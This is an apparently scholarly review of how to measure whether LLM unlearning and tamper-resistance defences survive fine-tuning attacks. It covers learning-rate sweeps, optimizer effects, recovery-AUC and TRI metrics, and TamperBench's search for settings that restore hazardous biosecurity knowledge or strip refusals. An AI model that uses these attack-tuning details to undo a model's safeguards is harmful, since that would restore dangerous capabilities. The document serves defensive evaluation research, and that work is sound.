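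The attack does give strong evidence that the methods had not removed the knowledge. It raised RMU's biosecurity score from 32.9% to 69.4%. To gain that much by learning, the model would have had to pick up the answers to about 620 questions from 50 documents, or more than 12 from each. The answers were far more likely still in the weights. The attack also restored ordinary knowledge. After Adaptive-RMU, accuracy on a small sample of general computer-security questions fell to 30%, and the attack returned it to its original 75%.

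### A lower learning rate can make every method look robust

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) uses one to build a guard for Gemma-2-2B. When enough words in a text trigger features linked to hazardous biology, the guard sets those features to a large negative value. Because the guard leaves the model's weights unchanged, it can protect only a model that stays on the developer's servers, where customers may fine-tune the model but cannot switch the guard off.

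To test it, they fine-tuned six versions of the model for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. The RMU model's biosecurity accuracy rose quickly and ended above that of the original model after the same training. The original model's accuracy rose slowly when the guard was active only while the model answered questions. When the guard was active during fine-tuning, its accuracy stayed near chance for about six epochs and then began to rise.

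They then repeated the experiment at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, and accuracy barely changed for any version. The lower rate removed the differences between the methods, so the results no longer ranked them. A tester who ran only this second experiment would conclude that RMU resists relearning as well as the guard does.

Muhamed and colleagues trained on the WMDP biosecurity test questions themselves, so the rise at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ mixes recovered knowledge with memorised answers and overstates how much RMU had hidden. But at 1×10⁻⁶, the model did not learn the answers even after ten passes over the test questions. An attack that weak is a poor test for hidden knowledge. This suggests that testers could check any fixed attack by running it on data that contain the answers, and raise the learning rate if the score does not move.

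The researchers conclude from this result that companies offering fine-tuning as a service could limit the learning rate. This could help where the company controls the training, but it does nothing for open-weight models, whose attackers choose their own rate. A customer of a fine-tuning service could also compensate for a lower rate with more steps, unless the company limited those too.

### How two methods can swap places

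With AdamW, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, or less. The sum of the rates over a run is therefore a rough limit on how far the attack can move any weight. In the TRIAGE attack, the rate falls steadily from 1×10⁻⁵ to zero over about 65 steps, so the sum is

65 × 1×10⁻⁵ ÷ 2 ≈ 3.3×10⁻⁴.

This example uses two invented methods and an attack that updates all the weights, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Method A changed the weights a lot, and undoing it means moving them by about 1×10⁻³. Method B changed them a little, and moves of 2×10⁻⁴ are enough to undo it. But like TAR, Method B left the model's error very steep around its weights, so large early steps wreck the model. Both models score 25% before the attack.

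| Learning rate | Farthest a weight can move | Method A after attack | Method B after attack | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 3.3×10⁻⁵ | 26% | 27% | No difference |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁴ | 34% | 58% | A |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 3.3×10⁻³ | 66% | 31% | B |
| Best of the three | | 66% | 58% | B |

Method A seems safer by 24 points at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, but method B seems safer by 35 points at 1×10⁻⁴. An attacker who tries all three learning rates recovers 66% from A and 58% from B, so B is slightly safer against such an attacker, and the fixed attack at 1×10⁻⁵ ranks the two methods in the wrong order. A stronger attack also doesn't always recover more, since raising the learning rate tenfold recovers 27 points less from method B.

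Both kinds of behaviour occur in real models. Siddiqui et al. found that methods that moved the weights further were generally harder to reverse, and Qi et al. found attacks on TAR that failed because the opening steps were too large. The example shows that the order at one learning rate holds at other rates only if all the methods respond to the rate similarly, which a tester has to measure. It does not show that any pair of methods in TRIAGE would swap places.

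Ataee and Triantafillou describe a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ as the conservative end of the usual range. It is conservative in that it assumes the attacker makes little effort. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, the conservative choice is the strongest attack that fits the budget, which is why Lee and colleagues drew their worst-case curve from ten learning rates.

A learning-rate sweep would have taken little time. An unlearning run took 10 to 15 minutes for about 500 steps, so at the same speed a 65-step attack takes less than two minutes. Trying ten learning rates would take about 20 minutes of training per model, plus the time to score the results. By comparison, the TRIAGE measurements took two to three hours for each of the smaller models and nine to ten hours for each version of Qwen3-32B. Testing even three rates, one of them well above 1×10⁻⁵, would show whether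 the ranking is stable.

### Why learning rates do not carry over between optimizers

To support their setting, Ataee and Triantafillou write that attacks in earlier work typically recover knowledge at learning rates between 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵, citing Lynch and colleagues and Deeb and Roger. But Deeb and Roger swept six rates from 1×10⁻⁷ to 3.2×10⁻⁶, all below that range, and used the Lion optimizer, not AdamW.

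Plain gradient descent scales each move by the gradient, AdamW divides the gradient's size out, and Lion uses only the sign of its running average, so the same rate produces different moves. The table compares the typical move per step at a rate of 1×10⁻⁵, ignoring weight shrinkage:

| Gradients that one weight receives | Gradient descent | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 1×10⁻⁸ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ |
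| Always 0.1 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ |
| Randomly +0.1 or −0.1 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1.8×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁵ |

The AdamW figure in the last row comes from its running average of gradients, in which the newest gradient usually counts for 10%. When the gradients' signs are random, they mostly cancel out, and the average has a typical size of about 0.018. AdamW divides this by the gradient's usual size, 0.1, so the weight moves by about 18% of the learning rate.

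To match Lion at 3.2×10⁻⁶ on such a weight, AdamW would need a rate of 3.2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.18, or about 1.8×10⁻⁵. On a weight with a steady gradient, it would need only 3.2×10⁻⁶. So Deeb and Roger's highest rate may correspond to an AdamW rate inside the range that Ataee and Triantafillou give, at least for the noisier weights, but their lowest rates certainly do not. No single conversion factor exists, because the mixture of signal and noise differs between weights and changes with the batch size and during training. Deeb and Roger also searched over rates to find their strongest attack, which supports sweeping the rate rather than using any particular AdamW setting.

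The number of weights an attack trains also matters. The attacks by Qi and colleagues that broke TAR used AdamW at 2×10⁻⁵, inside the stated range, but most of them updated every weight. For LoRA, Che and colleagues used rates of 5×10⁻⁵ and 1×10⁻⁴, five to ten times the rate in TRIAGE. TRIAGE's rate was still high enough to restore the hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, but a method that resisted it would need testing at higher rates before anyone could call it robust.

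### Rankings that depend on the attack data

Fixing the attack also fixes the data the attacker trains on. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct and WMDP's biosecurity questions. They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In-domain relearning trains on samples from the forget set, as TRIAGE does. Out-of-domain fine-tuning trains on an unrelated task, which was either solving school mathematics problems, judging whether a film review is positive, or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

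They group the methods into families by how each one unlearns:

| Family | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO |
| Representation misalignment | Disrupts the activations on hazardous text | RMU, Circuit Breakers |
| Rejection-based | Trains the model to refuse or to profess ignorance | DPO, ELM |

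Among methods without special protection against tampering, the divergence-driven ones generally resisted in-domain relearning best. Out-of-domain fine-tuning could reverse this order, and NPO was then less robust than RMU in multiple-choice accuracy. DPO withstood fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better than the other rejection-based methods, but had no consistent advantage against training on the forget set.

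Fan and colleagues found that in-domain relearning recovered more overall, and they call it the worst case. Out-of-domain fine-tuning is still worth testing because it represents a different kind of user. Someone who wants the hazardous knowledge and has papers on the subject will train on them, but a company that fine-tunes the model to mark mathematics homework may bring the knowledge back without knowing it. A developer worried mainly about the second case would choose wrongly between NPO and RMU if the only ranking came from relearning on forget-set data. Methods that resisted in-domain relearning also tended to resist jailbreak prompts, while resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning was a poorer guide to jailbreak resistance.

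Divergence-driven methods may resist attack partly because they damage the model's ability to write. NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability but much worse on tests that require a written answer, and it often produced nonsense on hazardous questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that this loss of fluency is why these methods resist jailbreaks. The loss may also slow relearning, since the attack has to restore the model's ability to write about biology before it can recover the answers.

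Methods designed for robustness usually resisted both kinds of fine-tuning better than the methods they build on. NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was more resistant than NPO alone, and TAR was more resistant than RMU, but RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU. TAR's scores on the written-answer tests also dropped markedly, so its higher ranking has the same problem as NPO's.

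## Summarising a relearning curve by its area

The fixed attack by Ataee and Triantafillou scored each model only once, so it could not show which models recovered first. A relearning curve shows this, but its many scores make it hard to compare dozens of models. One way to reduce each curve to a single number is to take the area under it (AUC). Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, call their version the recovery AUC. A lower value means the model recovered more slowly within the budget.

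### How the recovery AUC works

Tang and Khanna developed CLReg, a training term that developers can add to an existing unlearning method. It pulls the model's activations on each forget-set question towards those on a paraphrase, and pushes them away from its activations on the retain set. They wanted to know whether this separation makes the knowledge harder to recover.

They started from a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on TOFU and unlearned 400 question-and-answer pairs. The attack trains on 40 of these pairs, chosen at random, for 64 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. At a batch size of 4, this is about six passes over the data. After 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, they measure the average probability the model gives to the correct answers to all 400 questions. They then rescale it:

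yₜ = (pₜ − p₀) ÷ (p_FT − p₀).

Here pₜ is the probability at evaluation t, p₀ is the probability before the attack, and p_FT is the fine-tuned model's probability before unlearning. If the fine-tuned model gives the answers a probability of 0.9, the unlearned model gives them 0.1 and the attack raises this to 0.5, then y = (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, so the attack has recovered half of the probability that unlearning removed.

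The eight evaluations form seven intervals. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the average height over an interval is the mean of its two ends:

recovery AUC = (1 ÷ 7) × sum over the seven intervals of (y at the start + y at the end) ÷ 2.

A model that never recovers scores 0, and one that recovered completely at once would score close to 1.

After SimNPO, the attack closed 53% of the gap to the fine-tuned model within 32 steps. The test includes the 40 pairs the attacker trained on, but recovering only those would bring y to about 0.1, so most of the recovery was on questions the attacker had not used.

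Tang and Khanna repeated the comparison with three training seeds:

| Recovery AUC | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| Change | −0.069 | −0.134 | −0.100 | −0.101 |

They report the change as −0.101 ± 0.032, where 0.032 is the standard deviation of the three changes. The change is negative for every seed, but three seeds are too few to estimate its size precisely. If the changes are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.18 to −0.02.

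CLReg at its default strength often made the model produce garbled text when asked about the forgotten authors, and this damage could explain the slower relearning. A run at 0.3 times the default strength makes this explanation less likely. A gibberish classifier scored its answers as slightly more coherent than those of plain SimNPO, yet its recovery AUC was 0.212, compared with 0.310 for SimNPO and 0.241 at the default strength. These figures come from one seed, so the difference between the two strengths could be chance.

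### Changing the horizontal axis can reverse the ranking

The evaluations in this attack are one step apart at the start and 32 steps apart at the end, but the recovery AUC gives every interval the same weight. Two invented models show the effect.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

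Model A recovers slowly but completely. Model B recovers half of the knowledge in two steps and then stops at 60%. With equally weighted intervals, the interval averages for model A are 0.025, 0.075, 0.15, 0.3, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.95, which gives 2.85 ÷ 7 = 0.41. Model B gets 3.45 ÷ 7 = 0.49, so A looks more resistant.

The area per training step is the sum of each average times the number of steps in its interval (1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), divided by the 64 total steps. This gives 49.2 ÷ 64 = 0.77 for model A and 37.5 ÷ 64 = 0.59 for model B, so B looks more resistant.

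The first four intervals cover steps 0 to 8, an eighth of the attack, but get four sevenths of the weight in the first calculation, while the second half of the attack gets one seventh. Apart from the first interval, equal weighting is equivalent to plotting the curve on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the budget counts the same. That is reasonable if the tester does not know whether an attacker will run two steps or 50. Weighting by steps treats every budget from 0 to 64 as equally likely, so short attacks have little effect on the result.

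Equal weighting also makes the result depend on which steps the tester evaluates. Suppose the tester adds evaluations at steps 24, 40, 48 and 56, and the new scores fall on the lines already drawn. The equally weighted area rises from 0.41 to 0.59 for model A and from 0.49 to 0.53 for model B. This reverses the ranking, although neither curve has changed. The area per step stays the same.

Tang and Khanna state which axis they use, so readers can interpret their area of 0.33 for SimNPO, but it is still easy to misread as the average recovery over 64 steps. Unless the curve fell after step 32, the second half of the attack alone adds at least 0.53 × 32 ÷ 64 = 0.27 to that average, so the average is almost certainly higher than 0.33.

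### Where the curve starts and stops

The area misses fast recovery if the first evaluation after step 0 comes too late. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tests edits that suppress a secret a model has memorised, and counts the steps until the model gives the secret a probability above 90%. After training on the secret itself, every edited model got there within one to three steps. If a tester scored such a model only every 100 steps, the trapezoid rule would give a gradual rise from step 0 to step 100, and the area over 500 steps would be 0.9. A model that actually took 100 steps to recover would get the same score.

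The end point matters because a method that delays recovery until step 100 scores 0 in a 64-step attack. For the same reason, the early and late risers in the first section ranked differently when averaged over 500 steps than over 1,000. Tang and Khanna accordingly claim that CLReg slows relearning, not that it prevents it.

### What counts as full recovery

Rescaling a curve requires a reference point for y = 1. Tang and Khanna use the fine-tuned model before any attack, while Deeb and Roger use the original model after the same attack. If the attack teaches a useful skill, Tang and Khanna's choice can give values of y above 1.

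Neither choice accounts for how fast a model without the knowledge would learn. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and the scores that testers use, compares the change during relearning with the change in a model trained only on the retain set. In its results, many unlearned models recover faster than this control. TOFU makes such a control available, and Tang and Khanna use one elsewhere in their study, but they compute recovery AUC only for unlearned models. The attack's 40 pairs probably include some about most of the 20 forgotten authors, so the control might learn something from them.

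### Dividing by a small headroom

The denominator p_FT − p₀ is the headroom, or the amount that unlearning removed. When it is small, small errors in pₜ cause large errors in y. If the fine-tuned model gives the answers a probability of 0.90 and the unlearned model gives 0.85, an error of 0.02 in pₜ changes y by 0.4. If the unlearned model gives 0.10, the same error changes y by 0.025.

Rescaling gives a meaningless result when the headroom is negative. In the attack by Ataee and Triantafillou, the model treated with Obliviate started 0.2 points above the original model on biosecurity and gained 0.7 points. Its rescaled gain is 0.7 ÷ −0.2 = −3.5, which would make a method that had removed nothing look the most resistant.

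Rescaling can also hide what the attacker ends up with. The starting probabilities in the table below come from Tang and Khanna's main experiment, whose runs differ slightly from the ones they attacked. The last column converts each recovery AUC back into an average probability over the eight evaluations, assuming that the fine-tuned model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.9.

| Method | Probability before attack | Recovery AUC | Average probability during attack |
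|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.383 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO | 0.12 | 0.329 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.068 | 0.39 |
| Gradient difference with CLReg | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.11 | 0.228 | 0.29 |
| NPO with CLReg | 0.29 | 0.077 | 0.34 |

NPO seems almost five times as resistant as SimNPO, but the attacker gets about the same probability of a correct answer from both, because much more of the knowledge was still accessible in the NPO model before relearning. The first three methods stay within about three points of each other for any assumed fine-tuned model value from 0.9 to 1. Tang and Khanna write that NPO barely relearns, which leaves CLReg nothing to improve. The recovery AUC rises slightly when they add CLReg to NPO, but the attacker still gets a lower probability of a correct answer, because that probability is lower before relearning.

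Comparing models that start at nearly the same accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### One run or the worst-case curve

Tang and Khanna measure the area under the relearning curve at one learning rate, so their result depends on that rate suiting every model. A tester who has run a sweep could instead use the area under the worst-case curve, which takes the attacker's best score at each step. In the earlier invented example with three learning rates, the average scores per step between steps 10 and 500 are 46%, 50% and 27%, and the worst-case curve averages 56%. The run with the largest area represents an attacker who must choose one learning rate without knowing how many steps they will have, while the worst-case curve represents an attacker who knows the budget and has found the best rate for it.

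Averaging the areas over all settings would let failed attacks hide successful ones, as TAR's average over 28 attacks did. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, optimizer and length of their attack on TOFU. Plain gradient descent left every model, including the control, at its starting score, and the Adafactor optimizer severely damaged the general ability of all of them. They excluded such settings, and in each of the remaining eight, their pruning method had the lowest score after the attack among the unlearned models.

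### Adding general ability to the area

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, use an area to measure tamper resistance, and count general ability as well as hazardous knowledge. At each step t they calculate

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is the average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this product over the whole attack:

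TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to T.

As written, the TRI formula would give values in the hundreds for a 500-step attack. The published values are all below 0.4, so they must be averages over the steps. A higher TRI means more resistance, the opposite of recovery AUC.

Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that scores taken only before and after an attack don't show when a defence fails during the attack. Suppose two models both begin with a safety of 0.75, the level of random guessing, and end at 0.3, while their capability stays at 0.6. The first model's safety holds until step 400, but the second's has collapsed by step 100. Both finish with a TRS of 0.18, but the first has a TRI of 0.42 and the second 0.21.

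Multiplying the two scores at each step, before averaging, avoids giving a model credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose safety is 1 and capability is 0.2 in the first half of an attack, and the values swap in the second half. The product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the average of the products is 0.2.

They attacked eleven models with four sets of training data, updating all the weights for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and scoring the models every 100 steps. The table shows seven of the eleven.

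| Model | Defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation Rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Two models with no tampering defence lead the ranking. The TRI measures the level of the relearning curve rather than how much it rises, so a model that never learned much hazardous biology does well even if it doesn't resist tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini's synthetic training data may explain its score.

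The gap of 0.005 between latent adversarial training and the undefended Llama 3.1 is too small to show that the defence works, because halving the batch size changed the TRI of Llama 3.1 by 0.022. Each test uses only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, and the undefended model is a later release than the one the defences protect. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude from the attacks and the two batch sizes that the TRI depends more on the model than on the attack settings, but they used only one learning rate and did not try LoRA.

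TAR shows the risk of counting errors as safety. Its safety averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only 8.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Multiplying by capability, which averaged 0.144, brought its TRI down to 0.145 (the accompanying text gives 0.161). A score for safety alone would have ranked this broken model very highly.

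However, the product treats lost ability the same before and after the attack. A model that is weak at step 0 is worse for ordinary users, whereas a model that becomes useless during an attack also stops the attacker, at least in that run. TAR's developers accepted the second outcome, but Dahlgren and Muhamed count it as a failure, which is the safer choice because an attacker can start again.

Plotting the two curves separately keeps this information. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) fine-tunes three unlearned models on a harmless news-classification task and tracks both their accuracy on the task and how much forgotten knowledge returns. The model with the flattest recovery curve also learned the task least. Another model, treated with the paper's own method, recovered almost as little forgotten knowledge, but its task accuracy rose from about 61% to 85%. A recovery AUC would score these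 two models about the same, although only the second could still learn something new.

### The smoothed maximum

The 100-epoch attacks by Sondej and Yang and by Xiao and colleagues lead to neither an area nor a final score. Both groups smooth the curve and report its highest point:

smoothed maximum = max over windows of (average accuracy within the window).

Xiao and colleagues use windows of 10 epochs for WMDP and 3 epochs for the 30-epoch attack on Years. They take the maximum because some runs continue past the best number of epochs. With an area, the decline after the peak would count as resistance, although an attacker could stop at the peak.

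The smoothing reduces how much lucky epochs raise the score. Suppose a model's accuracy varies randomly around its true level with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently in each epoch. The best of 100 epochs would be about 10 points too high on average, but the best of ten separate 10-epoch windows would be only about 2 points too high. In real runs, neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so smoothing helps less than this. It also doesn't reduce the luck in which questions are held out, because these stay the same throughout the attack.

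However, smoothing hides short peaks. If accuracy is 60% for three epochs of a ten-epoch window and 40% for the other seven, the smoothed value is 46%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) avoids this by reporting the highest unsmoothed score across three learning rates, measured on the part of the forget set that the attacker did not use. It then averages that score over three runs of the whole attack, which reduces the variance but does not remove the upward bias from picking the highest score.

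A smoothed maximum can fall below the starting score. After unlearning with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, Qwen3-8B scored 29.5% on biosecurity, and its smoothed maximum during the attack was 26.1%. Xiao and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign that the attack recovered nothing. The attacker's best available result was still 29.5%, because they could choose not to train.

### Which question each score answers

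The table applies several scores to the invented models A and B.

| Score | Model A | Model B | More resistant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery at step 64 | 1.00 | 0.60 | B | How much does the attacker have when the budget runs out? |
| Highest recovery | 1.00 | 0.60 | B | What is the best result the attacker could stop at? |
| Area with equal intervals | 0.41 | 0.49 | A | How much does the attacker have on average, if each doubling of the budget counts the same? |
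| Area per step | 0.77 | 0.59 | B | How much does the attacker have on average, if each step counts the same? |
| Steps to recover 50% | 11 | 2 | A | How quickly does half of the knowledge come back? |
| Steps to recover 90% | 32 | never | B | How long does nearly complete recovery take? |

The smoothed maximum measures the highest level of recovered knowledge that the attacker can sustain over several epochs. The TRI measures how well the model combines ignorance of hazardous biology with general ability, averaged over the attack.

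For an open-weight model, the highest recovery is usually the more relevant score, because an attacker can easily run extra steps and keep the best version. The areas are more relevant for modelling someone who fine-tunes for a short and unpredictable time, such as a company that could accidentally restore the knowledge, provided the attack uses the kind of data the company would use.

The choice of score also changes how large an improvement looks. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with a version of NPO, in an attack of up to 1,000 steps on at most 50 examples. Its recovery AUC was 31.5, a quarter lower than NPO's 42.0, but the model took 820 steps to reach 90% recovery, nearly three times as many as NPO's 290. If the AUC were the average recovery per step, a model that reached 90% at step 290 and stayed there would score at least 0.9 × 710 ÷ 1,000, or 64%, over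 the full 1,000 steps. Either NPO's curve fell later, or the area uses a different axis or scale, so the shared name "recovery AUC" is not enough to make the 42.0 comparable with the figures from Tang and Khanna.

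## Forty search trials for every model and attack

A score taken from a relearning curve describes only the attack settings that produced the curve. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates chosen in advance and kept the other settings fixed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) varied several settings at once and let a program pick the values. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. For eight of the nine, the program had 40 trials on each model to find the settings that made the model most harmful, or 8 × 21 × 40 = 6,720 trials in all.

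TamperBench scores whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether unlearned knowledge comes back. A model that refuses a request may already know the answer, in which case an attack only has to make it willing to answer. The scores are therefore no evidence for or against any unlearning method. Hossain and colleagues note that their toolkit could also evaluate models that lack the knowledge, but they did not test this. Recovery experiments can still use the same search method.

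### Models, attacks and scores

The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences, including TAR. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on ordinary text, to simulate a developer accidentally removing the safeguards. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters how the model represents the prompt internally.

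Hossain and colleagues grade the answers with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing its answer was. A model that averages 0.74 may therefore have answered nearly all of the requests, some of them vaguely, rather than 74% of them. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for the main results, and a smaller model fine-tuned to reproduce such grades gave largely the same pattern.

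They measure general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options.

### How the program chooses settings

| Setting | What the search can choose |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Any value from 1×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻³ |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine decay |
| Prompt format | One of three |
| LoRA rank (LoRA attacks only) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

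Every fine-tuning attack uses AdamW, a batch size of 16 and 1,350 examples. The learning rates range from 1×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻³, as in Lee and colleagues' work. The search draws them on a logarithmic scale, so a rate between 1×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁵ is as likely as one between 1×10⁻⁴ and 1×10⁻³. Drawing them evenly on a linear scale would put 90% of the trials above 1×10⁻⁴.

Hossain and colleagues also list one epoch as a fixed setting. At 16 examples per step, one pass over the data takes about 85 steps, so the four longest settings would be identical if training stopped there. A step count can override the number of epochs in the Hugging Face trainer they used, and it probably did here. The longest runs would then go over the data about 12 times.

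For a LoRA attack, the table allows 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations at each learning rate. With ten learning rates, that makes 1,440 combinations, and 40 trials can cover less than 3% of them. The program, a free tool called Optuna, therefore uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. By default it picks the first ten trials at random. It then splits the finished trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest, and estimates how common each setting is in both groups. From a batch of candidates, it tries the one with the highest value of

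(how common the setting is among the best trials) ÷ (how common it is among the rest).

Suppose an estimated 50% of the best trials and 10% of the others use learning rates near 1×10⁻⁴, while 5% of the best and 30% of the others use rates near 1×10⁻⁶. The ratios are 5 and 0.17, so the program will mostly try rates near 1×10⁻⁴.

The search can only find attacks within its ranges. TamperBench does not vary the warm-up, although a longer warm-up was the main change that made Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR reliable. It also does not vary the optimizer or the amount of data. Hossain and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 70 trials per search. With AdamW and 64 harmful examples, the best trials scored about 0.63. Adding two other optimizers to the search produced no stronger attacks, but using 3,000 examples raised the best scores to about 0.7. The choice of data would probably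 matter more in a recovery experiment, since Yoon and colleagues found that even the wording of the attack data changed how much knowledge was recovered.

### Why the search needs a limit on lost ability

The program searches for the highest StrongREJECT score, regardless of general ability. Hossain and colleagues then discard every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy and report the most harmful remaining trial. A model that starts at 40% can fall to 36% without the trial being discarded.

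Without this limit, the search can pick a broken model. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples, the most harmful trial lowered its MMLU-Pro score by about 41 percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, the same kind of attack lowered the score of Llama 3 8B, defended with ReFAT, from 40% to 0%. Guessing among ten options scores 10%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The harmfulness grader judges whether an answer sounds specific and convincing but cannot check whether it would work. Hossain and colleagues think models this damaged are unlikely to give an attacker practical help.

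A looser limit on lost ability gives higher harmfulness scores. In the earlier version, raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness by at least 0.1 for three Qwen3 models and for Llama 3 8B with a defence called Triplet. Removing the limit often produced the highest scores, with even larger losses of ability. How well Triplet seems to work therefore depends partly on how much ability we assume an attacker will give up.

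In a test of eight attacks on six models, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 10% or more in 28 of the 48 cases. In those cases, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions usually fell by at least 10% too, so MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for them. But it did not correlate with LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research, so a model could stay within the limit and still lose skills that matter for hazardous biology.

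In recovery experiments, a broken model causes the opposite error. The attack seems to have failed because the model scores near 25% on WMDP, as happened in several attacks on TAR. A search that maximises WMDP accuracy will mostly avoid broken models even if no limit is set. Testers would still need a limit when a grader scores written answers, or when they want to show whether the attacker ends up with a usable model.

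The limit also depends on the model's score before the attack. TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the other released defences scored at least 40%. Part of the gap came from format, because 22% of TAR's responses did not give the letter that the scoring program looked for. When a language model graded the answers instead, TAR's score rose to 24%. The limit is measured against the model just before the attack, so it does not count the ability that TAR had already lost. If Hossain and colleagues had compared TAR with the undefended Llama model, TAR would have exceeded the limit before the attack began.

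### What the search found

For all 21 models, including the five with published defences, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit. The figure was 0.68 in the earlier version, where attacks used at most 300 harmful examples and 512 steps, compared with 1,350 and 1,024 in the current one. Stronger attacks probably explain much of the rise, although Hossain and colleagues also changed other details.

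In the earlier version, Triplet lowered the average over malicious attacks by 0.25 compared with undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct, but it lowered the worst case by only 0.01. An attacker who tried every method would have done about as well against Triplet as against no defence. In the current version, scored by the smaller grader, TAR averages 0.41 and Triplet (now listed as CRL) 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR is harder to attack on average, but the search still included an attack that succeeded against it. TAR also has by far the lowest general ability of the defences.

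The earlier version also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same harmful data. LoRA was at least as harmful on 14 of the 21 models, with similar or smaller losses of ability, and it used less compute. The comparison is fairer than one that tests each attack at a single learning rate, because both attacks had 40 trials and the full range of learning rates.

Hossain and colleagues also tested models with more than eight billion weights, but they ran only 30 trials per search and used only one or two of the nine attacks. If 5% of settings succeed, 30 random trials miss them all 21% of the time, compared with 13% for 40 trials. A tester who uses fewer attacks is also more likely to miss one that would have worked. The smaller search could therefore explain a low score for a larger model.

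### How many trials are enough?

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to a random search, where p is the share of settings in the search range that succeed and n is the number of trials.

| Share of settings that succeed | 4 trials | 10 trials | 40 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

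If 5% of an attack's hyperparameter settings succeed, a developer who tries 4 at random has an 81% chance of seeing only failures. With 40 random trials, that chance falls to 13%.

When an attack needs several settings to be right together, the configurations that work can easily make up only about 5% of the search space. Suppose an attack works only at learning rates between 2×10⁻⁵ and 1×10⁻⁴, with one of the three prompt formats and at least 256 steps. Those learning rates cover 23% of the range on a logarithmic scale. Only one of the three formats and three of the six step counts work, so the share falls to 23% × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 4%.

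Adding a setting to the search lowers the share further. If the program also chose among three warm-up lengths and only the longest worked, the share would fall from 5% to 1.7%, and 40 random trials would find a successful attack only 49% of the time. But if the search leaves out a warm-up that the attack needs, no number of trials will find a successful attack.

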